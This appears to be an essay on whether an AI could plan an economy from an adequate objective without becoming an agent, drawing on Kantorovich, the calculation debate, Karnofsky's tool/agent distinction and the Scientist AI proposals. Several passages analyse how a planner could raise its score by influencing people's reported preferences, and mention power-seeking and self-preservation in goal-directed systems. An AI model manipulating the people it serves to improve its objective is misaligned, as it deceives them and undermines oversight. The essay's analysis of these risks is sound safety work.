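# Can an AI plan a whole economy with an adequate objective and without becoming an agent?

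## What would it mean for an AI to plan an economy without being an agent?

An economic planner is the system, human or machine, that decides what an economy produces and who receives it. Market economies have no such planner. Firms and households decide separately, and prices connect their decisions. In the Soviet Union, the state was the planner. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich formulated planning as the problem of maximizing a function in 1939. In his Nobel lecture, *Mathematics in Economics*, Kantorovich (1975) recalled that the state had to plan for a vast country in enough detail to set tasks for single enterprises, with no earlier experience or theory to go on. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) returns to his method to ask whether an economy with no humans in production or management would run on a central plan or on competing agents.

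An AI agent is, roughly, an AI system that pursues goals by acting in the world, and much of the worry about advanced AI is about agents. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, summarize the theoretical case for this worry. Self-preservation and power help with almost any goal, so a capable goal-directed system will tend to seek both. An AI in charge of an economy would start with a great deal of power, so it is attractive to look for a planner that is a non-agentic optimizer. Such a system would work like a calculator, taking in an objective and data, returning the best plan, and doing nothing else.

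The doubt that an AI could plan an economy without being an agent comes from the socialist calculation debate. From the 1920s to the 1940s, economists argued over whether any planner could have the knowledge that good planning requires. If nobody can give an AI that knowledge, it may have to gather it itself, which would make it less like a calculator and more like an agent.

### Planning as optimization

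Mathematically, planning has three parts. A plan is a list of quantities, the objective is a function that scores each possible plan, and the constraints determine which plans the economy's resources and techniques allow. The planner looks for the allowed plan with the highest score.

Take an economy with two goods and two scarce resources. A unit of bread takes one unit of labour and one of energy. A coat takes two units of labour and one of energy. There are 100 units of labour and 80 of energy, and the objective counts each unit of bread as worth 3 and each coat as worth 4. Writing x for bread and y for coats, the problem is:

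Maximize 3x + 4y, subject to x + 2y ≤ 100 (labour), x + y ≤ 80 (energy), and neither x nor y below zero.

Everything here is linear, so the allowed plans form a region with straight edges. At least one of its four corners has the highest score, so we only need to check those.

| Bread | Coats | Labour used | Energy used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 240 |
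| 0 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 200 |
| 60 | 20 | 100 | 80 | 260 |

The best plan is 60 bread and 20 coats, which uses up both resources and scores 260. With 101 units of labour instead of 100, the best plan becomes 59 bread and 21 coats, which scores 261. With 100 units of labour and 81 units of energy instead of 80, it becomes 62 bread and 19 coats, which scores 262. An extra unit of labour therefore adds 1 to the score, and an extra unit of energy adds 2. These increases are called the shadow prices of the two resources.

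Shadow prices also give a proof that the plan is the best one. Multiplying each constraint by its shadow price (1 for labour and 2 for energy) and adding the results gives (x + 2y) + 2(x + y) ≤ 100 + 160. This simplifies to 3x + 4y ≤ 260, so no allowed plan can score above 260.

The economist Tjalling Koopmans, who shared the 1975 prize with Kantorovich, gave a checklist that serves the same purpose for larger problems. *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses* (Koopmans 1975) lists four conditions: every process in use makes zero profit at the shadow prices, no available process makes a positive profit, any good left over has a price of zero, and no price is negative. Bread makes zero profit because it is worth 3 and uses labour worth 1 and energy worth 2. So does a coat, which is worth 4 and uses labour worth 2 and energy worth 2. Suppose someone proposes boots, which take one unit of labour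 and two of energy. A pair costs 5 at the shadow prices, so boots belong in the plan only if the objective values them above 5. A factory manager could work that out without seeing the rest of the plan, which is why Kantorovich hoped that such prices would let local managers make decisions that served the whole economy. McAllester goes further and calls central optimization of this kind "essentially equivalent" to a free market of profit-seeking agents.

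A planner cannot use shadow prices to decide what the objective should be, because they can be calculated only after somebody has chosen its weights. Kantorovich called them "objectively determined valuations", but they can change when the weights do. If the weight on coats rises from 4 to 5, the best plan is still 60 bread and 20 coats, but the shadow price of labour rises from 1 to 2 and that of energy falls from 2 to 1, even though the workers and power stations are the same. In Koopmans's summary of Kantorovich's book, the method attains the goal "set by the planning body".

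Shalizi's essay *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) points out that Kantorovich sometimes avoided weights by fixing the proportions of goods and asking for as much as possible in those proportions. In the example, ordering three units of bread per coat also gives 60 units of bread and 20 coats. But someone has to choose that ratio, which amounts to choosing the weights. McAllester's objective is consumption weighted by market price, and he openly sets aside the problem that this counts rich people's preferences more than poor people's.

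A real plan is much larger than this toy one, and its numbers are harder to get. Shalizi cites a count of 12 million distinct products in the Soviet Union in 1983. A coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so a plan has to treat coats in the two cities as different goods, and with a thousand locations, 12 million variables become 12 billion. He estimated that computing one such plan would take about a thousand years, even on generous assumptions about the software of 2012. Faster machines or better algorithms could weaken that argument, but they would do less to reduce what he says the planner must know. The planner needs data on every resource and every productive capacity, and that data has to come from people who may lie about both. Even if computing were free, the planner would still need this data and the weights.

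### Tools, agents and three capacities

The best-known attempt to separate calculators from agents is *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a 2012 critique of a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. In it, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described two programs that both start by calculating which action would maximize some parameter, given the existing data. A tool then displays the result in a form that people can use, while an agent carries out the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one, and has no reason to trick a driver who prefers another road.

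On this account, the bread-and-coats program is a tool if it prints "60 bread, 20 coats" for a minister to consider, and an agent if it sends the orders to the bakeries itself. The distinction is clear and useful, but it depends only on what happens after the calculation. Two planning systems might print plans for a minister to sign. One works from last year's figures. The other chooses which households to question each month, includes small trials in its plans to see how shoppers respond, and words its summaries so that the minister will agree to them. Karnofsky's definition does not fit the second system well, even though the system does not execute anything.

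Karnofsky saw part of the difficulty. Critics had told him that a tool might need to collect data to score its options, and that collecting data is something an agent does. He replied that a tool works from a fixed data set. If more data would help, it can report what to collect and why, and people can decide. He also allowed it a few simple, safe ways of fetching data, with more freedom later as people gained confidence in it. That reply is sensible, but it makes being a tool a matter of degree.

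Current designs for safe AI make the trouble with the labels "tool" and "agent" plainer. Bengio and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI, built around a Predictor that estimates how probable statements are and has no preference about what its answers lead to. Any goal-seeking happens in separate code around the Predictor, called the scaffold. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the scaffold as receiving the goal, developing a plan and proposing actions, and locates the system's agency there. In Karnofsky's vocabulary, however, the scaffold is a tool as long as it only proposes the plan and a person makes the final decision.

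Other writers do not draw a single line between agents and non-agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade systems on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) uses five dimensions, and *Active Inference* (2026) objects that numbered levels of autonomy conflate several different things. These schemes also have to cover self-driving cars and chatbots. For an economic planner, we need only consider three places where Karnofsky's two-step program could change: the data it uses, its criteria for choosing an output, and what happens to the output afterwards. Each corresponds to a capacity.

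Inquiry means choosing questions or trials to learn something that will improve later plans. Suppose the bread-and-coats planner is unsure of the weight on coats. The best plan is the same for any weight between 3 and 6, so the planner only needs to learn whether the true weight lies outside that range. It could ask households, or it could plan for 25 coats and see whether households take them all. Making 25 coats leaves labour for only 50 bread, which lowers the score from 260 to 250. A non-agentic optimizer would never choose that plan, because it scores worse on the present objective. A planner with inquiry might, because it also counts what the trial could do for next year's plan.

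A planner inquires when it acts in order to learn something, such as making extra coats to see how the price changes. In McAllester's model, market prices shift as production changes, so the planner has to measure them again after every adjustment. This is only receiving data, not inquiry, if the planner bases each adjustment on the prices it has already measured.

Influence here means choosing outputs partly for their effect on what people want, believe or report. Any published plan will affect people, as a weather forecast does, but a system can predict those effects without choosing its outputs to cause them. Bengio and colleagues base their design on this difference. Their Predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers, but its training never rewards an answer for its effects.

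A system has execution when its outputs take effect without a separate decision by someone else.

A system can have inquiry, influence or execution without the other two. The bread-and-coats program has only execution when it is connected to the bakeries and given fixed weights. Survey software that picks its next question based on the last answer has inquiry. A program that drafts announcements to get households to ask for less coal has influence, even if an official reads them out. Agency, in this sense, is the degree to which a system pursues a goal over time through these three.

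### What the objective has to do

A non-agentic optimizer can be only as good as its objective. An adequate objective meets three conditions.

An adequate objective ranks plans as the people affected would. If they would give up a coat for one more unit of bread, an objective that gives bread a weight of 3 and coats a weight of 4 is wrong, however accurately the planner has measured the supply of labour. Kantorovich conceded that mathematical models described industrial production better than demand and consumer preferences, and that this made the objective hard to choose.

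An adequate objective also stays right as goods and wants change. A cold winter may double what people would give for a coat. If somebody invents a heater, the function 3x + 4y has no term for it. An objective that was perfect when written can therefore fail this condition within a year.

An adequate objective also holds up when a planner optimizes it hard. Suppose bread had a weight of 3 and coats a weight of 6.1. A plan of 60 bread and 20 coats would score 302, and a plan of 50 coats and no bread would score 305, so the optimizer would stop making bread for a gain of 3 points. The weight of 3 may describe very well how people feel about one unit of bread more or less when they have 60, but it doesn't show how much the last unit is worth to them. An objective can be accurate about every plan that anyone has tried and still be badly wrong about the plans a strong optimizer would choose. Anyone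 would notice that bread was missing from a list of two goods, but perhaps not from a list of 12 billion.

### The argument in four steps

The case against a non-agentic planner can now be set out as a chain.

1. An adequate objective needs knowledge that nobody can hand over to the planner.
2. Getting that knowledge takes inquiry.
3. Inquiry combined with optimization makes influence profitable, in the sense that influencing people raises the planner's score.
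4. A system with both inquiry and influence is an agent.

If all four claims hold, any planner with an adequate objective will be an agent. The argument fails if any one of them is false, and they need quite different kinds of evidence.

Whether people can hand the knowledge over is a question of both theory and fact. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) recounts the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that no single mind can ever have all of it, and the texts of the calculation debate give the reasons for this view and the replies to it. The record of Soviet, Hungarian and Chilean planning shows what planners could and could not find out, and research on machine learning shows how much a computer can recover from records of what people do.

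Simulations have more trouble with this step. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, examines a benchmark in which a computational planner competes with simulated markets in invented economies of 150 sectors. The planner wins easily, with an average welfare loss of 0.10 against 0.31 for the plain market and 0.27 for an improved one. But the planner uses the whole table of which sector supplies which, and the market's firms do not. In one representative world, about two-fifths of the sectors had no firms. Fernández Salguero concludes that the result verifies the software but does not show that planning is better. Another limit would be harder to remove with better design. Wants in these worlds exist as numbers before the planner starts, and the dispute is about whether real wants do too.

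Even if the knowledge cannot simply be handed to the planner, it does not follow that the planner must look for it. The useful evidence here is statistical theory on when passive records are enough to reveal what people want and when a trial is needed, together with comparisons between systems that choose their own data and systems that do not. Institutions matter too. Karnofsky thought that "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops", which is a reason to doubt any planner that calculates once from a fixed objective. He proposed letting people run the loop, with the machine suggesting what to find out and people deciding whether to do it. Whether they could keep that up for a whole economy is a practical question.

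The claim about influence is the most mathematical of the four. While the weights are fixed at 3 and 4, no leaflet can alter a plan's score. If the planner instead learns the weights from households, and scores each plan by the weights they report afterwards, a leaflet can raise the score without giving anyone more goods. For example, a leaflet praising bread that moves its reported weight from 3 to 3.5 raises the score of the same 60 bread and 20 coats from 260 to 290. The gain depends on details such as whether the objective counts what people wanted before the leaflet or after it. Formal models can show which details matter, and experiments can show whether real systems exploit them. Some widely used systems may already do this. Bengio and colleagues argue that training language models on human feedback rewards outputs for their effect on the people who rate them.

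The final step, from inquiry and influence to agency, depends partly on how agency is defined. A 1997 definition by Stan Franklin and Art Graesser, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reprint, describes an autonomous agent as a system that pursues its own agenda and acts on its surroundings partly to change what it will sense later. A planner that sends out extra coats to see who takes them comes close to meeting this definition before it has influenced anybody. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier proposal for Scientist AI, instead names three pillars of agency: intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the means of acting in the world). It holds that removing any one of them removes most of the danger of losing control. A planner whose every proposal goes to an independent ministry has few affordances, whatever it may be trying to learn. The final step therefore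 also depends on whether the ministry still makes a real decision when it signs. The programmer Jaan Tallinn doubted that such separations were stable. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), a published exchange, he said that a "trivial" extra program could turn a system that answers questions into one that acts. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* adds that competition would push people to make the change.

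## What did the calculation debate show about a planner's knowledge?

The socialist calculation debate began with an essay that hardly questioned the planner's objective, though writers who doubt that anyone could give a planner the knowledge it needs usually cite this debate. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a state that owned every mine and factory could not work out how to use them, but he granted that its administrators "may know exactly what goods are most urgently needed".

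### Mises and the missing prices

In Mises's example, people can tell without arithmetic that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800, and can decide whether they would rather have 1,000 of wine than 500 of oil. Choosing how to produce these goods is harder. A state that wants more electricity, for instance, can dam a river or extend a coal mine. Each project uses a different mixture of steel, cement, skilled labour and years of waiting, and an engineer in a market economy compares them by adding up prices. If the state owns all the steel, nobody buys or sells it, so it has no price. Without prices, the engineer has no common unit for adding tonnes of steel to hours of labour.

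Mises even described how the planners could learn what consumers want. The state hands out coupons for goods, and people swap them. If one cigar trades for five cigarettes, an office that hands out three cigarettes in place of a cigar gives the recipient too little. When that rate changes, the administrators can see which goods to make more of.

Mises made another concession that seems much more important now than it did in 1920. He wrote that planners might value a machine or a worker by calculating how much less well they could satisfy people's needs without it. This is close to a shadow price, except that it is found by removing a unit instead of adding one. Mises objected that the planners could not express such values in money, but Kantorovich's method doesn't need money, because it expresses every shadow price in the units of the objective.

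The part of the argument that survives concerns the planner's data and brainpower. A planner can remove a unit of labour on paper only after putting the whole problem on paper. Mises thought that no single mind could survey all the possibilities of production without prices. In *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, the best-known modern defence of planning against Mises, Cottrell and Cockshott (1993) focus on the word "mind" and ask whether a computer could do what a person cannot.

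Some of Mises's followers would reject this reading. In *Why a Socialist Economy Is "Impossible"*, a postscript to the essay, Salerno insists that Mises proved socialism literally impossible, a stronger claim than that planners lack local knowledge. Mises allowed one exception, an economy in which the same events recur for ever. It could copy the last arrangement the market had reached and never calculate again.

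### Lange's board

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, which appeared in two parts in 1936 and 1937. In his scheme, as *Capitalism as socialism* summarizes it, people choose freely what they buy and where they work, so consumer goods and labour have real markets. Capital goods have no market, so a central board publishes accounting prices for them. Managers must treat these prices as given, use the cheapest method of production, and expand output until one more unit costs as much as it sells for. The board raises the price of steel, for example, when managers ask for more than there is, and lowers it when steel piles up. Lange expected the board to begin with the prices it inherited and make fairly small changes, in a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise.

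In a simple example with bread and coats, the board sets the prices of both labour and energy. Shoppers pay 3 for bread and 4 for a coat, and the board starts with both inputs at 1. Bread then costs 2 to make and a coat costs 3, so every manager wants to expand and both inputs run short. If the board's corrections bring labour to 1 and energy to 2, both goods break even. Those are the shadow prices, and the board has found them without knowing how either good is made.

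A manager at those prices breaks even on any quantity, so the prices alone won't lead to 60 bread and 20 coats. Something else must settle the amounts, such as costs that rise with output or shoppers who pay less when there is more on the shelves. Managers' plans also don't fit together while the prices are wrong. In a market, scarce steel goes to whoever pays most, but Cottrell and Cockshott, who are socialists themselves, say Lange doesn't explain who would get it under the board, or how to stop one missed delivery from causing the next.

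Lange's scheme has no written objective and relies instead on a market in consumer goods, much as Mises's example of cigars and cigarettes did. Shoppers supply the weights by buying things, so the board never learns that bread has a weight of 3, and each new list of prices works as a kind of experiment on the shoppers. Lange wanted society to control the distribution of income so that the weights would not simply follow private wealth.

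### Hayek asks who knows

Friedrich Hayek, a younger economist in Mises's circle, thought economists had been careless with the word "data", which means "things given". In *Economics and knowledge*, Hayek (1937) asked to whom the facts were supposed to be given. In his housebuilding example, brickmakers and plumbers prepare materials for some number of houses while buyers save for some number, and nobody sees both totals. If the numbers match, everyone can carry out their plans. An economist who starts by assuming that everybody knows all the facts has assumed the match instead of explaining it.

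Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, turned this into an argument against central planning. He wrote that besides scientific knowledge there is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, an estate agent knows about opportunities that may be gone next week, and a factory worker knows that a machine is idle. Prices let other people act on such facts without learning them. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of users cut back on it, though very few know why.

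Nearly all of these examples concern the constraints. Idle machines, empty holds and lost tin mines determine what an economy can make, not what people want from it. Hayek's argument with the economist Joseph Schumpeter also concerns the constraints. Schumpeter had said that consumers who value goods thereby also value the means of producing them. Hayek answered that this follows only for a mind that also knows the supply of every input. The objective appears mostly in a single clause of the essay, where Hayek describes the problem as using resources "for ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". The case against an AI planner depends heavily on that claim, but Hayek gave it much less support than he gave the rest of his argument.

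For decades, most economists thought that Lange had won. *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024) quotes the socialist economist Robert Heilbroner, who recalled this view in a 1990 article that also conceded Mises had been right. The main reassessment, Don Lavoie's *Rivalry and Central Planning* (1985), argued that the two sides had talked past each other. Lange showed how a planner could reach the right prices if tastes and techniques stayed the same, while Mises and Hayek were asking how anyone could keep up when both were changing. On Lavoie's reading, the planner's problem is that it cannot write down the equations it would need to solve, not that there are too many of them.

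People who use the debate against an AI planner may therefore mean that there is too much information to process, that people cannot put it into words and send it, or that the information does not exist until people choose and compete. Different evidence would refute each claim, and some claims matter more than others for the planner's objective.

### Is there too much to process?

A computer that found a good plan before the plan went out of date would refute this claim. In a 1967 essay, Lange considered the matter nearly settled. He said that if he were rewriting his old articles, he would put the equations on a computer and have the solution "in less than a second". He saw the market as a calculating device from before electronics. Cottrell and Cockshott argued in 1993 that existing machines could already do the calculations for a planned economy, provided that the planners chose efficient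 algorithms and used labour time as their unit of account. Their argument is hard to reconcile with Shalizi's figure of a thousand years, partly because they disagree about whether to compute a single optimum for 12 billion variables or a workable plan that balances.

Hayek's point about speed still matters, because a perfect plan for last month's economy may be a bad one today. But faster computers help shorten that delay, so a shortage of computing power seems a weak argument against AI planning.

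Cottrell and Cockshott also doubted that a planner needs a common unit. A butterfly weighs the energy it spends on flying against the nectar it may find, and its nervous system does this without arithmetic. They suggested that neural networks might balance an economy in a similar way. Such a system would still need an objective, even if it didn't need prices. Evolution selected butterflies for survival, engineers usually train a neural network by minimizing a single number, and Cockshott's own 1990 procedure measured each plan against a list of desired outputs that someone had to write.

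A result announced by Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues (2026) seems to set a harder limit. In *A Formalization of Austrian Economics*, they restate the foundations of Mises's theory of human action as axioms in first-order logic and use a computer to check that the axioms are consistent. They then outline a problem for later papers, named CALC, which is to determine whether a given economy has a feasible allocation that reaches a given target. They write that once they have added production to the axioms, the theory will contain an economy for every Turing machine (an idealized computer with unlimited time and memory) and every input. A method that solved CALC for all of these economies could then determine whether any program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that, so CALC would be undecidable.

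The proof has not yet appeared, but its assumptions already limit what it could show. The result is about a single algorithm that must handle every possible economy, including economies that never end, since the axioms give each moment a successor. A real planner has to plan only one economy, and by a deadline. Checking four corners was enough in the bread and coats example, and a five-year plan in whole units has a finite, though enormous, number of candidates. Any remaining limit would also apply to a market if its people and firms are physical systems that a computer could simulate. CALC starts from a given target, so it cannot show that targets are hard to state.

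Komendarczyk and colleagues say they do not mean to exclude an omniscient planner, one with full insight into everybody's valuations and the future. Their result covers algorithms on physical devices and formulas in a finite language. An AI planner is an algorithm on a physical device, so the theorem would apply to it, but it rules out only a universal method, which no planner needs.

This claim is about the search for a plan once the planner has both the constraints and the objective. Most of that information is in the constraints, which need a recipe for every way of making each good and a count of everything that goes into it. An objective like 3x + 4y needs only one weight per good.

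### Can people say what they know?

Hayek wrote that knowledge of time and place "by its nature cannot enter into statistics" because statisticians get totals by lumping together things that differ in place and quality. Those differences may be just what a decision depends on. This is a good argument against planning from totals, but a weaker one against a planner that can read every message. The shipper can tell such a planner that the hold will be half empty on Thursday. Hayek accepted that others could use such knowledge with the shipper's "active coöperation", and a planner able to talk with millions of people at once might get more cooperation than a ministry could in 1945. Cottrell and Cockshott consider the argument out of date wherever it rests on the limits of communication and storage.

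In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the stronger claim that we can know more than we can tell. For example, we can recognize a face among thousands without being able to say how. Knowledge that people use but cannot fully put into words is called tacit knowledge. An experienced baker may judge dough by touch and get more bread out of the same flour than a beginner with the written recipe, but could not fully convey that skill by answering a questionnaire.

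If another person or a machine could do as well as the baker using only what can be sent, such as instructions, measurements or video, that would refute the claim that such knowledge cannot leave the person who has it. Machine learning from recordings is the obvious candidate. The baker would not need to put the skill into words, because it may be possible to copy a skill that nobody can describe.

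So far this again concerns the constraints, since the baker's touch affects how much bread there can be. Tacit wants are a different matter. I may be unable to explain why one coat looks right on me and another doesn't, but the planner needs only my ranking, which I can give by pointing. Mises relied on this when he said that people who know their own minds can value consumer goods directly. But I can point only to things that somebody has put in front of me. No household will ever compare more than a tiny fraction of 12 billion goods, and nobody can compare whole economies by trying each one.

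People can also fail to pass on knowledge that they could easily state. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* gives the case of a software developer who knows that a cache keeps users' data for 72 hours after they delete it. The developer thinks of this as an engineering trade-off and doesn't realize it affects privacy. If a planner asked that developer to list every threat to privacy, the cache would not be on the list. Prices don't help either, because nobody buys or sells the 72-hour delay. This seems to me the most serious form of the problem for an objective, because the missing item is something people care about and could describe in one sentence if asked the right question.

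### Does the knowledge exist before people choose?

*Oskar Lange and the Competitive Solution* (2014) presents the boldest version of the Austrian case, that without private ownership and free enterprise, the information that coordinates a society "cannot be created". If this applies to information about what people want, no survey or computer could supply the planner's objective, because that information would not exist.

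The economist Israel Kirzner supplied part of the reasoning in *Competition and Entrepreneurship* (1973), which described entrepreneurs as people alert to opportunities that others have overlooked. Someone who searches already knows what is missing, whereas an alert person notices something nobody had thought to look for, such as that a cloth sells for 5 in one town and 8 in the next. But the price gap existed before anyone noticed it, so alertness is a reason to think that some facts would go unnoticed without entrepreneurs, but not to think that those facts depend on entrepreneurs to exist.

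Techniques are similar, in that whether a new alloy survives at 900 degrees doesn't depend on whether firms compete to sell it, but somebody has to heat it to find out. Cottrell and Cockshott accept that planners would need such trials and propose an "innovation budget", a share of society's labour that people with new ideas could apply for. Two or more agencies would allocate it, so that an idea one agency refused could still get support from another. A planned economy that kept up with markets in new products and methods would refute the claim as it applies to techniques. The innovation budget is a reasonable reply, but it is also a concession, because a planner that sets aside labour for trials in order to learn no longer works from fixed data.

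On wants, the original texts give the bold version surprisingly little support. In 1937 Hayek counted people's preferences among the objective facts, and he set changes of taste aside as outside his subject. For Mises, exchange gives rise to the price. Suppose one smoker would give up a cigar for three cigarettes and another would want at least eight. Nobody may have the going rate of five in mind until they trade. But both smokers' limits existed before the trade, and a planner who knew everyone's limits could calculate a rate from them.

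The 2026 axioms are similar. Komendarczyk and colleagues assume that at every moment each person has a complete ranking of the ends that matter to their choices. Others can learn the ranking only from what the person does, and no axiom relates today's ranking to tomorrow's. In their computer-checked model, Robinson Crusoe fishes in deep water on even days and from the shore on odd days, and his preferences reverse each time. An objective copied from his choices on an even day would be wrong the next day, but anyone who knew the pattern could write an objective that depends on the date. So even in a system built on Mises's premises, there is a fact about what Crusoe wants at each moment, though the axioms don't imply that anyone can know today what he will want tomorrow.

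New goods are harder. A woman who has never seen a heater has no opinion about heaters, but there may still be a fact about what she would give for one after a week's use, and an objective could include that fact. In principle, a planner could test this by forecasting people's choices before they have encountered a new good, then offering it to them. If the forecasts matched their choices about as well as the same people's choices match from one week to the next, it would be difficult to argue that the want formed only when they were offered the good. Bad forecasts would prove less, because the forecaster might be at fault.

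Other wants depend on the plan itself. Suppose a town can build either tramlines or roads. After ten years with either, its residents would score the form of transport they got at 8 and the other at 5. A planner could know all these scores and still be unable to rank the plans as the people affected would, because they would prefer whichever plan they got. The planner could ask today's residents, but somebody would first have to decide that their opinion outranks that of people who have lived with the result. Even an omniscient planner would face this problem, because the objective doesn't specify whose opinion should count more.

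The most radical possibility is that for some choices there is no fact beforehand, not even about what the person would choose. Someone torn between two careers may settle what they value only by picking one. An objective cannot include a preference that doesn't exist yet. At best it could score both careers equally, or give credit to plans that leave the choice open. This possibility is also a problem for defenders of markets. If there was no preference to know before the market opened, the market did not discover one, and a planner who guessed differently was not wrong. Cottrell and Cockshott make a related complaint that Mises could not show that production for profit satisfies wants best without the kind of social welfare function he avoided.

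An Austrian economist could answer that an economy does well when people's plans fit together, as in Hayek's example, where brickmakers prepare for as many houses as buyers are saving for. This standard is appealing, and nobody has to rank whole economies to check it. But an optimizer could not use it in place of an objective, because many different sets of plans fit together and some of them would leave people miserable. Hayek saw this difficulty too, and noted that people's plans may fit together only because some people never learn of facts that would have changed their minds.

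## Where would the planner's objective come from?

Even if everyone's wants were settled and consistent, somebody would still have to turn them into an objective. In the bread-and-coats economy, that meant choosing two numbers. A national plan needs far more numbers, and they can come from only a few sources.

### A weight for every good, place and date

An optimizer improves a plan by giving up some of one good to get more of another, so the objective needs an exchange rate for every possible swap. In *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi imagines planners deciding how many extra reusable, unbleached cloth nappies would make up for one fewer queen-size, light blue cotton bed-sheet.

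Each good would need a separate weight in each place. If a coat had the same weight everywhere, the optimizer would send coats to whichever town took the fewest resources to supply, probably the one with the coat factory. The weights would also have to vary by date, because a coat that arrives in April doesn't help someone who needed it in January. Setting weights for each week of a year would increase Shalizi's 12 billion variables to more than 600 billion.

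The objective doesn't need a separate weight for all of these. Nobody wants a ball bearing for its own sake, so once the things people use have weights, the calculation gives bearings a shadow price. Whatever remains when the plan ends does need a weight. If machines left over on the last day of a five-year plan count for nothing, the plan will stop maintaining them well before then. Planners could also produce weights in bulk by a rule, such as tying the weight of a coat to the local temperature. But somebody has to choose any such rule, and it determines who gets what.

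A wrong weight can remove a good that people value from the plan. Suppose people's true weights are 3 for bread and 4 for coats, but the planner enters 7 for coats. The old plan of 60 bread and 20 coats now scores 320, while 50 coats and no bread scores 350, so the optimizer chooses the plan without bread.

| Weight entered for coats | Plan chosen | Score at the true weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
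| Below 3 | 80 bread, no coats | 240 | 20 |
| Between 3 and 6 | 60 bread, 20 coats | 260 | 0 |
| Above 6 | No bread, 50 coats | 200 | 60 |

The planner can get a weight wrong by nearly half without losing anything, but a slightly larger error can lose almost a quarter of the score. When the true objective is linear, the loss can't exceed a sum with one term for each good. Each term is the error in the good's weight multiplied by the difference between its quantity in the chosen plan and its quantity in the right one. The limit holds because the chosen plan scores at least as well as the right one at the weights the planner entered. In this example the limit is 3 × 30 = 90, and the actual loss is 60. With billions of goods, even tiny errors can make the sum large.

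### Fixing the proportions

Kantorovich fixed the proportions of goods in advance, as a "given assortment". Shalizi says this has "all the advantages of theft over honest toil"; it assumes the right proportions instead of working them out. It gave the best plan earlier only because three units of bread per coat was the right ratio. With one unit of bread per coat, the plan makes about 33 of each, leaves 13 units of energy unused, and scores 233 instead of 260.

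Fixed proportions do worst when techniques change. Suppose someone finds a way to make a coat with one unit of labour instead of two. A plan fixed at three units of bread per coat stays at 60 bread and 20 coats because energy has run out, so the saved labour goes unused. Fixed weights of 3 for bread and 4 for coats change the plan too much, to 80 coats and no bread. People would presumably want a few more coats and nearly as much bread as before, but neither a fixed ratio nor fixed weights can express that.

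Modern planning proposals still use a given assortment. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (Samothrakis, 2020) sorts citizens into consumption profiles and lists the goods that a person with each profile should receive. The plan's score, which Samothrakis calls its "humanity", depends on the target it meets worst, so a plan that delivers 95 per cent of the bread and 40 per cent of the coats would score 0.4. Maximizing this score means scaling up every target together until some resource runs out, which keeps the goods in the proportions set by the targets. The full reward also subtracts side effects, such as the carbon emitted in producing meat and milk, so somebody must still choose a weight for each one.

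Samothrakis has a fair reply to some of these objections. The proposal covers necessities, which most people rank in similar ways and which change slowly, and leaves the rest to the market. Fixed proportions are much easier to defend for flour, electricity and basic medicines than for everything an economy makes.

Planners could also fix the outputs and minimize the resources used. This works well when the resources share a physical unit. The first such problem Shalizi met was feeding astronauts all the nutrients they need with the least mass of food. The resources of a whole economy have no such common unit, so the planner needs a relative weighting of cotton, water and skilled labour.

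The weights would stop mattering in an economy rich enough to give everyone as much as they want of everything, a case Shalizi (2012) considers in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, a reply to critics of the first essay. Suppose people want no more than 50 bread and 15 coats. Making these takes 80 units of labour and 65 of energy, which leaves some of both resources unused, so every shadow price is zero and any positive weights give the same plan. A fully automated economy might come close to this for bread and coats, but it could not for houses with a view of one particular bay.

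### Asking the people in charge

The economist Alec Nove used the term "planners' preferences" for the value judgements in any choice of objective. If officials will make these judgements anyway, an economist could try to find out what they are and write them down.

Ragnar Frisch, a Norwegian who shared the first Nobel prize in economics in 1969, spent years on this question. In a lecture published by the Lindau Nobel Mediatheque, Frisch described a method he had developed partly through conversations with politicians, including Nehru in India and Nasser in Egypt. The expert guesses the politicians' objective from general knowledge of their party, refines it through interviews, then computes the best plan and shows it to them. If they dislike it, the expert adjusts the objective and tries again. This continues until they accept a plan or the expert explains that they can't have everything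 at once.

The interviews searched for the politician's point of indifference by repeated halving. Suppose the politician must choose between 10,000 unemployed with 2 per cent growth and 23,000 unemployed with 6 per cent growth. If the politician takes the first package, the expert raises its unemployment to the midpoint, 16,500, and asks again. If the politician still takes it, the next figure is 19,750, and if not, it is 13,250. Ten halvings narrow the range about a thousandfold. Frisch told politicians to answer as if Santa Claus were offering the packages, without considering what policies might produce them. He also noticed that people answered more slowly as they neared the point of indifference, so the expert could use a stopwatch to guess where it lay.

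In October 1970, Frisch tried this on a senior civil servant in the Norwegian finance ministry. The official listed 17 things that mattered, and the interview covered five of them: unemployment, growth, regional inequality, consumer prices and the trade balance. Frisch could check the answers against each other, because the exchange rate between unemployment and regional inequality should equal the product of two other rates from the interview. The two calculations gave 0.675 and about 0.72, which is quite close for so few questions.

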